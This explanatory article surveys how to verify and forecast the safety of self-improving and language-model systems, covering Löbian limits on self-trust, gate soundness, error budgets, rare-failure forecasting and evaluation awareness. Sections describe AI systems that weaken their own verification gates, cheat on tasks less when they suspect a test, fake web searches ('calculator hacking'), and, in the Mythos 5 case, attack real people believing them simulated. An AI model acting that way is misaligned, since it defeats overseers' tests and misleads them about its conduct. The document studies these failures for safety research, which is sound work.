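By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves P, then P" for some statement P, then T also proves P. So if T proved "if T proves that this change is safe, then it is safe" for every change, it would also prove that every change is safe, including the dangerous ones.

The current gate could instead accept a successor that reasons in a weaker system, one that T can prove correct. But that successor would need a successor with a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the last. The obstacle doesn't arise if the new gate only searches each program for a particular line. T can prove that such a gate accepts only programs with that line, without relying on T's own correctness.

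The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied such problems under the name "Vingean reflection". MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents reliable reasoning by self-improving agents as one part of ensuring that an "intelligence explosion" is aligned with human interests. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adopts the Vingean Principle, a requirement from earlier work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff. Under this principle, a result about trust should apply even when the earlier agent can't predict what the later one will do. The agent's trust in its future self therefore has to rest on an invariant, in the form of general properties, rather than on predicted outputs.

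Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and Demski and colleagues sketch some results for such agents. In the simplest result, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, where a policy specifies what it will do in every situation. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without a rewrite. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, both policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

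Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because one calculation fixes every later action, leaving no later decision to trust. They also analyse an agent that makes its choices one at a time, but their simplest proof requires what they call a "bold and unjustifiable" assumption that its decisions are good. Both results also allow an agent to be indifferent to a safeguard, in which case it has no reason to either keep or remove it.

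### Tests instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system whose designers include Jeff Clune, drops the proof requirement. It keeps an archive of coding agents and chooses one to modify based on its score and how many offspring it already has. It then tests the modified agent on benchmarks and adds it to the archive if it works. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), practical self-improving systems have generally replaced proof with approximate statistical checks or benchmark results. One such system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, changes its evaluators along with its agents.

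Tests allow a system to adopt useful changes that nobody could prove useful. But a benchmark score measures only how an agent did on the benchmark's tasks, whereas the original Gödel machine's theorem covers the rest of the machine's operation, if the axioms are true. If no benchmark task involves a safeguard, an agent can lose that safeguard without its score falling.

### Why no gate accepts exactly the improvements

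The proof by Moser and colleagues that no automatic gate can accept exactly the improvements starts from a precise definition of improvement. Let J(p) = 1 if program p, given the input 0, eventually stops and outputs 1, and let J(p) = 0 otherwise. A gate V(p, q) always stops and returns 1 to accept program q as a replacement for p, or 0 to reject it. It is *sound* if it accepts only improvements, and *complete* if it accepts all of them:

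- Sound: V(p, q) = 1 ⇒ J(q) > J(p).
- Complete: J(q) > J(p) ⇒ V(p, q) = 1.

To show that no gate is both sound and complete, let p be a program that outputs 0, and let q be the candidate that computes V(p, q), then outputs 0 if the result is 1 and 1 if the result is 0. A gate that accepts q isn't sound, and a gate that rejects q isn't complete.

The program q has to refer to its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem shows that such programs exist. For any computable transformation of programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transformed version. Here, the transformation turns a program e into one that runs the gate on e and then does the opposite of the gate's prediction.

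The theorem also applies to a gate that flips coins, even one that may be wrong up to a third of the time. A computer could try every sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict, which would give a perfect gate without coins, which the theorem rules out. Keeping the gate secret makes q harder to find, but q still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, though people can make mistakes.

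The result matters less for safety than it may seem to, because a gate can be sound if it is allowed to reject good changes. For example, Moser and colleagues show that a gate that requires a proof of improvement must reject infinitely many real improvements. A computer could list every change such a gate accepts by listing all proofs, but no computer can list all the real improvements, because confirming one may require proving that the old program runs forever. The drone company could accept this limitation and use only programs that provably call the height limiter.

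A time limit and a finite list of candidates make a reliable gate possible, because the gate can run every candidate up to the limit. q runs out of time before it can finish running the whole gate inside itself, so it scores 0.

The guarantee then covers only the timed score, which can rise while the true score falls. This happened with the drones that flew farther in ten minutes but less far on one battery. Moser and colleagues construct a series of accepted changes that halves the true score. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

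### Old scores under new conditions

Even a correct test result can become out of date. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied programs that need permission before they act. Language models repeatedly rewrote the programs to reduce their running costs. A separate record of each program's actions showed whether it had acted without permission. A program that refused every request did not count as correct.

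In one task, the starting program checked permission on every request. A typical improved version stored the result and checked again only when a version number changed. This used less computation and passed every test. The researchers then introduced delegated permissions, so that one permission could depend on another. Withdrawing a permission cancelled any that depended on it without changing their version numbers. The improved program therefore kept acting on a permission that no longer existed, while the starting program remained correct.

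The main experiment used archive and selection code from the Darwin Gödel Machine and from OpenEvolve, an open-source program-search system. Its 48 histories covered both systems, two language models, two kinds of new condition and six random seeds. After eight rounds, the researchers introduced the new condition and tests for it. But the search still ranked older programs by their scores from before the change.

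In 22 of the 48 histories, the search kept selecting the same unsafe program up to round 100, even though the archive also held a correct one. In one history, a program from round 3 stayed ranked first with its old score of 0.108. It scored 0 under the new tests, and the archive already held correct programs from rounds 9 and 13.

The old scores were accurate records of the old tests. "This program once passed" remains true forever, but "this program is safe under today's conditions" can become false without any change to the program. The researchers then took copies of the 48 histories at round 20, updated all the stored scores and feedback, and continued the search to round 60:

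| Scores used | Unsafe, original tests | Fully correct, original tests | Unsafe, independent tests | Fully correct, independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 | 7 | 25 | 6 |
| Refreshed | 0 | 48 | 3 | 43 |

The remaining programs did nothing without permission but failed to do some permitted work. The "original tests" included the tests for the new condition, while the independent tests used combinations of events that had never appeared during the search. One of the three still-unsafe programs stored separate answers for different requests but used one version number for all of them. After a change in permissions, checking request A updated that number, which made the old answer for request B look current.

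The choice of model does not explain the problem. All 22 persistent failures came from histories in which GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the changes, but the search also kept unsafe programs when it used Claude Sonnet 4.5. This happened in 12 of 24 histories from another task, which was built on Casbin, an existing access-control library. Rechecking the programs removed all 12 failures.

Which programs the system rechecks also matters. In a separate set of 72 histories, selection by old scores again left 22 unsafe programs in use. When the system rechecked only the starting points for new edits, all 22 stayed in use. Rechecking programs before use removed all 22 failures on the original tests, even though some edits still started from unsafe programs.

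A gate that rejects every bad change does not ensure safety if the current program is already unsafe. Zhang and colleagues gave two language models 42 failing programs each and asked for two repairs per program. In 14 cases, both repairs failed. Keeping the current program then always left an unsafe program running, while returning to the correct starting program always restored safety. In 24 further histories, a new requirement made every existing program wrong, including the starting one. Pausing prevented unauthorised actions until a new program passed, which took one round in 23 histories and two in the other.

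The starting program was also a better basis for repairs. When three weaker language models edited the failing versions, 14 of 42 programs were still unsafe after six rounds, compared with only one when they edited the starting program.

The search was still useful with these precautions. In a study of 288 histories, searches that used full testing from the start always ended with a correct program and reduced running costs by an average of 43%, not counting the tests. Searches that began with fewer tests and always edited the latest version reduced running costs by 61%, but only 193 of the 288 final programs were correct.

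The language models that wrote the changes stayed fixed, and the researchers supplied correct tests for the conditions they studied. The experiments therefore show how a search can preserve a failure, but not what happens when the models and the tests also change.

### An error budget for a lifetime of changes

If the company tests thousands of changes, some bad ones will pass by luck. With a 5% chance of error per test, the chance of accepting at least one of 40 worthless changes is 87% if the tests are independent. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead divide one error budget among all the tests the system will ever run.

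Let αₖ be the largest allowed chance that test k accepts a change that isn't an improvement. If the company sets αₖ = 0.05/2ᵏ, the first test gets 0.025, the second 0.0125, the third 0.00625, and so on. The chance that any test ever makes this mistake is at most the sum of the separate chances:

0.025 + 0.0125 + 0.00625 + … = 0.05.

The tests don't have to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it. The company therefore has to finalize the candidate change before it draws fresh test routes. It must also count failed tests, or it could repeatedly try the same worthless change at the generous first significance level.

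Wu and colleagues use a slower schedule in their experiments, αₖ = 0.05/[k(k + 1)], which also adds up to 0.05. To see why the choice matters, suppose a new program succeeds on five percentage points more routes than the old one. By their formula for one simple test, the company has at least a 90% chance of accepting it after n paired flights if

n > (2/0.05²)(√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/0.1))².

| Test | Level with 0.05/2ᵏ | Paired flights | Level with 0.05/[k(k + 1)] | Paired flights |
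|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 40 | 9,500 | 1 in 40 | 9,500 |
| 10th | 1 in 20,480 | 17,400 | 1 in 2,200 | 14,700 |
| 40th | 1 in 22 trillion | 39,900 | 1 in 32,800 | 18,000 |

Each paired flight runs both programs on the same simulated route. More efficient tests need fewer flights, but later changes still require stronger evidence than earlier ones.

In a small benchmark of numerical calculations, a quick test on eight tasks accepted at least one non-improvement in 76.5% of 2,000 simulated histories. With the error budget, this never happened, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the budget required about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for each change also accepted no non-improvements and needed fewer evaluations than the budget, so the benchmark doesn't show that the budget justified the extra evaluations.

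Wu and colleagues also tried the method while training an image classifier. The method accepted a change that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points. It then rejected one that had looked 0.4 points better during development but did slightly worse in 25,000 new comparisons.

The theorem is about the average of whatever score the company chooses, and Wu and colleagues say it doesn't bound catastrophic losses. A faster drone program could pass even if it flew the drone into a wall once in 100,000 flights.

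### Learners that outgrow their data

A self-modifying system may also change the kinds of rule it can learn. Suppose the system learns to predict from wind speed whether a landing will succeed. It predicts success whenever a polynomial in the wind speed is positive, and it may raise the polynomial's degree to fit past landings better. With 20 landings at different wind speeds, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any pattern of successes and failures, even one produced by coin tosses. A perfect match would therefore be no evidence that the rule will predict the next landing.

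Learning theorists measure this flexibility by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d in one variable, it is d + 1. If a fixed family has a finite VC dimension, a learner with enough independent examples from any fixed source will probably find a rule nearly as good as the best in the family.

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) proves that this guarantee survives self-modification if and only if the union of all the families the learner could reach has a finite VC dimension. Capping each family's VC dimension separately is not enough, because a learner that can choose among infinitely many single-rule families, each with a VC dimension of 0, may be able to fit anything.

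Under the proposed rule, a change must meet two conditions. The new family must lie inside a larger family that has limited VC dimension and that the designer fixes in advance. The error on separate validation data must also fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having. Since the old and new measurements may each be wrong by up to ε, the true error falls by at least τ. If the true error starts at 30% and the best possible rule has an error of 10%, a τ of 2% allows at most ten changes.

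A learner that fails these conditions may still predict well, as large neural networks often do despite a very high VC dimension. But the developer needs other evidence, because this theorem no longer provides a guarantee.

### Who may change the gate

Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget in a "protected verification layer" that candidates can't alter. If the search could reset the test counter to 1, it could keep reusing the 5% error budget. Wang and colleagues likewise say that a system under pressure to improve may weaken its own gate. They suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or allowing only changes that preserve the same limit. They don't claim to solve the resulting regress, in which each guard needs another guard.

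Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, describes a learner that identifies an unknown rule by asking a teacher questions, and that may rewrite the code that chooses them. A fixed guard blocks any question whose answer follows from earlier answers and asks a useful one from a prepared list instead. The learner therefore finishes within a known number of questions, however badly it rewrites that code. But the guard needs information to recognise when the learner has finished. Lu proves that no general procedure can work out this information from arbitrary code for the family of possible rules, so someone has to supply it.

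With a fixed gate, the drone company avoids the Löbian obstacle, because its engineers can check the gate themselves and the gate never has to approve a successor. But the gate can become outdated. In the experiments with delegated permissions, the unsafe programs would have kept passing if the researchers had not added new tests. "Fixed" should therefore mean that the search can't change the gate but people outside the search can.

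A gate that the system can revise, as in the Red Queen Gödel Machine, might adapt sooner. But the company would keep its invariant only if every revision preserved it, and a higher benchmark score doesn't establish that a revision does.

The company could also let the search add checks to the gate but never remove any. If the old gate is V and the search writes a new check W, a program must pass both. If V rejects every program that doesn't call the height limiter, then so does the combined gate, provided that W can't interfere with V and the gate treats a check that crashes or never finishes as a rejection. By induction, this remains true after any number of additions, and nobody has to prove anything about what the new checks accept or reject.

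Under this arrangement, the search can only make the gate stricter. One badly written check could block every new program, and the company would then need a safe program to fall back on. If the legal height limit rose from 120 to 150 metres, the search could not relax the old rule, so an engineer would have to.

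## Statistical forecasts of how often a system will fail

A gate can check that a program calls the height limiter, but it can't measure how often the program will crash on real deliveries. To estimate that, the company has to fly the program and count the crashes. Suppose it flies tonight's program 10,000 times without a crash.

### What a clean record supports

If every flight has the same probability p of a crash, and flights fail independently of one another, then n flights all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

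(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10,000 clean flights the limit is 3 in 10,000, so the company can't rule out a rate of 300 crashes per million deliveries. The true rate may be far lower, but 10,000 flights are too few to establish that. One crash would have raised the limit to about 4.7 in 10,000, and two crashes to about 6.3 in 10,000.

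Engineers often require critical aircraft systems to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show that this requirement is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year working life, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But to support that rate from operating records alone, a company would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand drones flying day and night about 340 years.

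In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this problem and found none that worked for systems like flight controls. One idea was to extrapolate from how much a program's reliability improves as programmers remove bugs. In one program, the probability of failure per input had fallen from 98% to 0.08% by the sixth stage of debugging. Butler and Finelli calculated that even if this trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

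Littlewood and Strigini observed the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so programmers fix those and are left with the ones that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

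Another idea is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote, which helps most if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that no practical experiment could confirm this independence at such low failure rates.

Testing faster than real time helps some systems. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected wait for a one-in-a-billion failure is 16 days. If the drone company's simulator runs 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 1,000 computers, it can fly 3 billion hours in 125 days. But this would give an upper bound on the crash rate only in the simulator, and by then the search might have replaced the program 125 times.

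When the program is replaced, the clean record applies only to the old program. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a small repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the program. They think the only way to regain high confidence is to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. The drone company has the same problem every evening, unless it can prove that the changes don't affect crashes.

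### Whether the tests represent real use

The calculation also assumes that the test flights resemble real deliveries. Littlewood and Strigini require the test cases to be statistically representative of the inputs the software receives in use, and note that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another. If the company tests in June and delivers in January, it cannot use the June record to set a limit on the January crash rate.

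Even flights from the right season may not be independent. Suppose the company made its 10,000 flights on 100 days, and the drones crash only in a certain kind of wind, which affects every flight that day. The company then has 100 independent observations, not 10,000. By the rule of three, it can conclude only that this wind blows on at most about 3% of days.

*Conformal prediction* needs a slightly weaker assumption, called *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the observations is equally probable. The method works with measurements as well as failures. Suppose tonight's program has made 99 landings, and the company has measured how far each one missed the target. If the next landing is exchangeable with those 99, its miss distance is equally likely to take any rank from 1st to 100th. So the probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the earlier misses is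 at least 95%. If that miss was 0.8 metres, the company can expect the drone to land within 0.8 metres of the target at least 95% of the time.

In general, the k-th smallest of n measured misses gives a guarantee of k/(n + 1). This formula requires no model of the drone or the wind, and it holds for any distribution of misses. However, the number of landings limits how strong the guarantee can be. With 99 landings, the largest miss gives a 99% guarantee, and a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 landings.

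The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If 90% of landings happen in calm weather and all of those fall inside the circle, while only half of the remaining 10%, in strong wind, do, the overall rate is still 95%. Someone standing near the target in a strong wind would have much less protection than the overall rate implies. Exchangeability fails when the season changes, when the company loads a new program, or when the drones' own behaviour changes the conditions they meet.

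### Extrapolating from near misses

The rule of three treats a flight that clears a wall by 5 metres the same as one that clears it by 5 centimetres. An engineer would learn more from the second. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use near misses to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of m queries, perhaps 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
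2. Estimate each query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's reply shows the bad behaviour. A query that the model refused in the test may still have a small p.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high.
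5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of queries in use, and convert the score there back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share falls almost linearly at high enough scores.

Suppose the fitted line gives a one-in-100 query an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and a one-in-1,000 query a probability of 10⁻⁴. On this scale, a straight line means the exponent shrinks by the same factor for every tenfold increase in queries. Here it shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, so the next exponents are about 2.7 and 1.8. A one-in-10,000 query would have a probability of about 0.2%, and a one-in-100,000 query about 1.7%.

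Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, mostly with requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because a developer may release a model based on them.

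They also forecast the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which can be high even when no single query is very risky. For example, 100,000 queries that each have a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful reply have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

The tail method can forecast further than the rule of three because it assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the last measured point. The rule of three makes no assumption about near misses. Jones and colleagues extended the line by at most three orders of magnitude, and always took the test queries and the later ones from the same source. People trying to misuse a model, however, may change their queries when the old ones fail.

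Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts with a toxicity label and measured the probability that a model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked for its large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 prompts, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

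Their analysis separates several causes of forecast error. Random variation in the top scores affects the forecast for every model and, with the usual settings, tends to make it too high. If the true tail bends instead of following a straight line, the forecast may be too high or too low. If the test entirely omits the most dangerous kind of input, the forecast will be too low, perhaps by a great deal.

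Suppose one delivery route in 2,000 passes a crane cable that the drone's sensors barely detect. A test of 500 randomly chosen routes has a 78% chance of including no such route, but 20,000 deliveries will include about ten. The drone's clearances on ordinary routes carry no information about the cable, so a better method of extrapolating from them wouldn't help.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small "test" part and a large "deployment" part. They use the small part to forecast the highest risks in the large part, and adjust the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast.

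A model could become easier to forecast by becoming more dangerous. In a version without safeguards, where the split also stayed fixed, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method prevents this by using only adjustments that would lower an input's risk score.

They tried it in two artificial settings. In the first, a language model had to keep a password secret from users who tried to extract it. This training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, whereas training the model to leak less cut it by a factor of less than 6. In the second, a simulated agent had to reach a goal without stepping on traps. There the squared error fell by a factor of 14, about the same as with ordinary training to collect more reward. Since these are squared errors, the typical error fell by a factor of roughly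 8 in the first setting and 4 in the second. The worst-case risk also fell in both.

On the toxic prompts, the same training initially ruined the models' replies. A gentler version kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The method looks promising for failures that the developer can already produce in training, but Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on new examples of the kinds of input they had trained on. If the training routes included no crane cable, the forecast could still fail to account for one.

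### Replaying real conversations

A developer that already has millions of users can get representative inputs by reusing their conversations with the previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried this with its GPT-5 series. The researchers took real conversations, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about tool use. The forecast for each kind was the share of replies that contained it. After the release, the researchers applied the same checks to real conversations with the new model to measure the forecasts' accuracy.

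The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether they would become more or less common 84% of the time. OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, cover only forbidden content. On behaviours covered by both methods, the simulation was right 92% of the time, while the older tests were right 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

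The simulation predicted the rates themselves less well. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared it with the assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The data did not support their registered prediction that the simulation would do better. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The simulation is therefore more useful for warning of large changes, which developers most need to know about before a release, than for estimating exact rates.

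The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own release, which matched real use. Most of the large errors remained, so they came from differences between the simulated and the real software. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since changed the part of the system it suspects was responsible.

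A realistic test environment is harder to provide when a model acts as an agent, because its next step depends on files, websites and the results of earlier steps. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model that compared real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model had aids that included the original run, a copy of the code and a record of past tool responses.

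Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so the team repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The typical error was a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75 with the private conversations. An independent auditor could therefore roughly forecast chat behaviour, though the study didn't test whether public data would work as well for agents.

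Even 1.3 million conversations are too few for very rare failures, such as a catastrophic reply that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

### Making rare failures common

*Importance sampling* makes rare failures more frequent in a test, then corrects the estimate for the increase. Suppose a dangerous gust hits one real flight in 1,000, and 2% of flights that meet one crash. If a simulator flies 10,000 ordinary flights, about ten will meet a gust, and probably none will crash. If the simulator instead puts a gust in half of the flights, about 5,000 will meet one and about 100 will crash. Since gusts are 500 times as common in the simulator as in reality, each crash counts as 1/500 of a crash. The estimate is therefore 0.2 crashes in 10,000 flights, or 2 in 100,000, which matches the true rate. The method depends on knowing how common gusts really are.

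Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply this to the different replies that a language model may give to the same request. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activations, and sample replies from that version. For a reply x to a request c, the weight is

p(x | c)/q(x | c),

where p is the probability that the original model would write x, and q is the probability under the unsafe version. The average weight of the harmful replies, counting harmless ones as zero, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful reply. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct samples would contain no harmful reply 95% of the time.

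They also found that testing only one reply per request can make a model look much safer than it is. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to bypass the models' safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it wrote its single most likely reply. When it wrote 10,000 varied replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Harmless-looking changes to the wording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording does not reliably predict the probability for another.

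The unsafe version must be able to produce every kind of harmful reply that the original could. If it almost never produces one kind, the estimate will usually leave that kind out, and the result won't show that it is missing. The method also needs the probabilities that both versions assign to each reply, which companies often don't share with outsiders.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only the model's replies. They split a rare event into a series of less rare ones. To find the probability that a prompt triggers an extremely long reply, they first find the length that a fixed share of replies exceed. They then create variations of the prompts behind those replies, find the length that the same share of the new replies exceed, and continue until they reach the target length. If the share is 10%, and after three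 rounds 30% of the replies are long enough, the probability is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003.

As few as 200 evaluations were enough for some estimates. But the prompts come from an artificial distribution that the researchers built with another language model, and building it with a different model gives different probabilities. Eshra and colleagues say the results are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

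### Models that suspect a test

All of these methods assume that the system behaves in a test as it would in use under the same conditions. A language model may recognize that it is in a test and behave differently. Developers can look for signs of this in the reasoning the model writes as it plans its actions. But the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. That could make it harder to detect when a model recognizes a test.

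Some evidence suggests that suspecting a test can have a large effect on a model's behaviour, though a model can also suspect a test without behaving differently. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 could cheat on a task by taking a forbidden shortcut. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single task, and the author describes them as very tentative.

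Suppose a model cheats on 7% of tasks when it suspects a test and on 34% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test on 95% of test tasks but only 5% of real ones, it will cheat on about 8% of test tasks and 33% of real ones. More tests of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the 8% figure.

A model that attacks because it thinks nobody is real may also look worse in a test than it would in use. But this belief can be mistaken and lead to a real attack, as it did in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the security test it was undergoing at AISI. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, and the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour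 as important evidence of a problem even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated.

A developer therefore can't correct a forecast without knowing how much, and in which direction, awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, such awareness was judged to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company published little or nothing about how this changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its safety argument the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

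Replaying real conversations makes tests harder to tell from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish the two, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the runs from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. They also counted how often the model mentioned being tested and how often it reasoned about who was checking its work. On all three measures, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones. Newer models may notice smaller differences, so a developer would have to repeat this comparison for each release.

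A control program can have a similar fault without having any beliefs. If the simulator's sensor readings are smoother than real ones, the search may produce a program that flies safely only when the readings are smooth. Its clean record in the simulator would then not be a reliable basis for estimating its crash rate over a town.

### A rate does not identify the failures

Suppose the company accurately forecasts one crash per 1,000 flights and plans 5,000 deliveries tomorrow. It should expect about five crashes. If flights fail independently, there is a 98% chance of between one and ten. The company can use the forecast to decide how many spare drones to buy, how much insurance it needs, or whether to fly at all. It can't use the forecast to decide which flights to cancel, because the forecast doesn't identify which ones will crash.

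Suppose one drone crashes at random once in 1,000 flights, and another crashes every time it flies under a certain bridge, which it does once in 1,000 flights. They have the same crash rate, so a long random sample of flights would give the same forecast for both. To tell which flights are risky, the company needs a predictor that uses information about each flight, as predictors of success on single tasks do.

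A failure rate is enough for a safety argument when the company can accept a few failures without knowing where they will happen, which depends on how much harm one failure can do. After 10,000 crash-free flights, the company can't rule out a crash rate of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, if a crash could do at most $20,000 of damage, the expected damage would be at most $6 per flight. If a crash could do $1 billion of damage, the expected damage could be as high as $300,000 per flight, and the company would need 50,000 times as many crash-free flights to bring that limit down to $6. Limiting the damage one crash can do would usually be easier, for example by keeping the drones away from a chemical plant.

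## Forecasts about systems that change their own inputs

Keeping drones away from a chemical plant limits the damage a crash can do, but it doesn't stop the crash rate from changing after the company has measured it. Suppose fast deliveries attract so many customers that orders double and the drones begin to crowd one another at the landing sites. The crash rate may rise even though the program and the weather haven't changed. The crowding is an example of *self-induced distribution shift*, a change in a system's inputs caused by its own behaviour.

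*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes changes that a system causes in its own inputs from changes that would happen anyway. When a crash predictor trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, its inputs change, but the predictor did not cause the change. A collision alarm that works well changes its own data, because drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen. That shift is welcome, but it makes the old crash records a poor guide to the future.

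### How a system changes its inputs

A system's predictions can change the outcomes it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to applicants it considers risky. The high rate makes them more likely to default, so the prediction helps to make itself true. A prediction can also make itself false. Krueger and colleagues recall a model that predicted a low risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. Their risk was low because doctors had treated them more aggressively, so it would rise if a hospital relaxed their treatment because of the prediction.

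People may also adapt to a system. Loan applicants who know that a bank penalizes open credit lines can close some, which improves their score without making them more likely to repay. Children might discover that a delivery drone hovers whenever someone stands on its landing spot and make a game of it, which no test flight would have included.

Finally, a system may train on what it produced. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise sections of a book, then to summarise the summaries, and so on up to the whole book. The training summaries came from earlier versions of the model, so when a new version ran the whole procedure, its higher levels received text unlike their training data. The researchers didn't measure the effect of this mismatch, but they trained the lower levels first because of it.

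### Retraining on data that the model changed

Perdomo and colleagues describe this kind of feedback with a function D. If θ stands for a model's parameters, D(θ) is the distribution of data that appears once people act on that model's predictions. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

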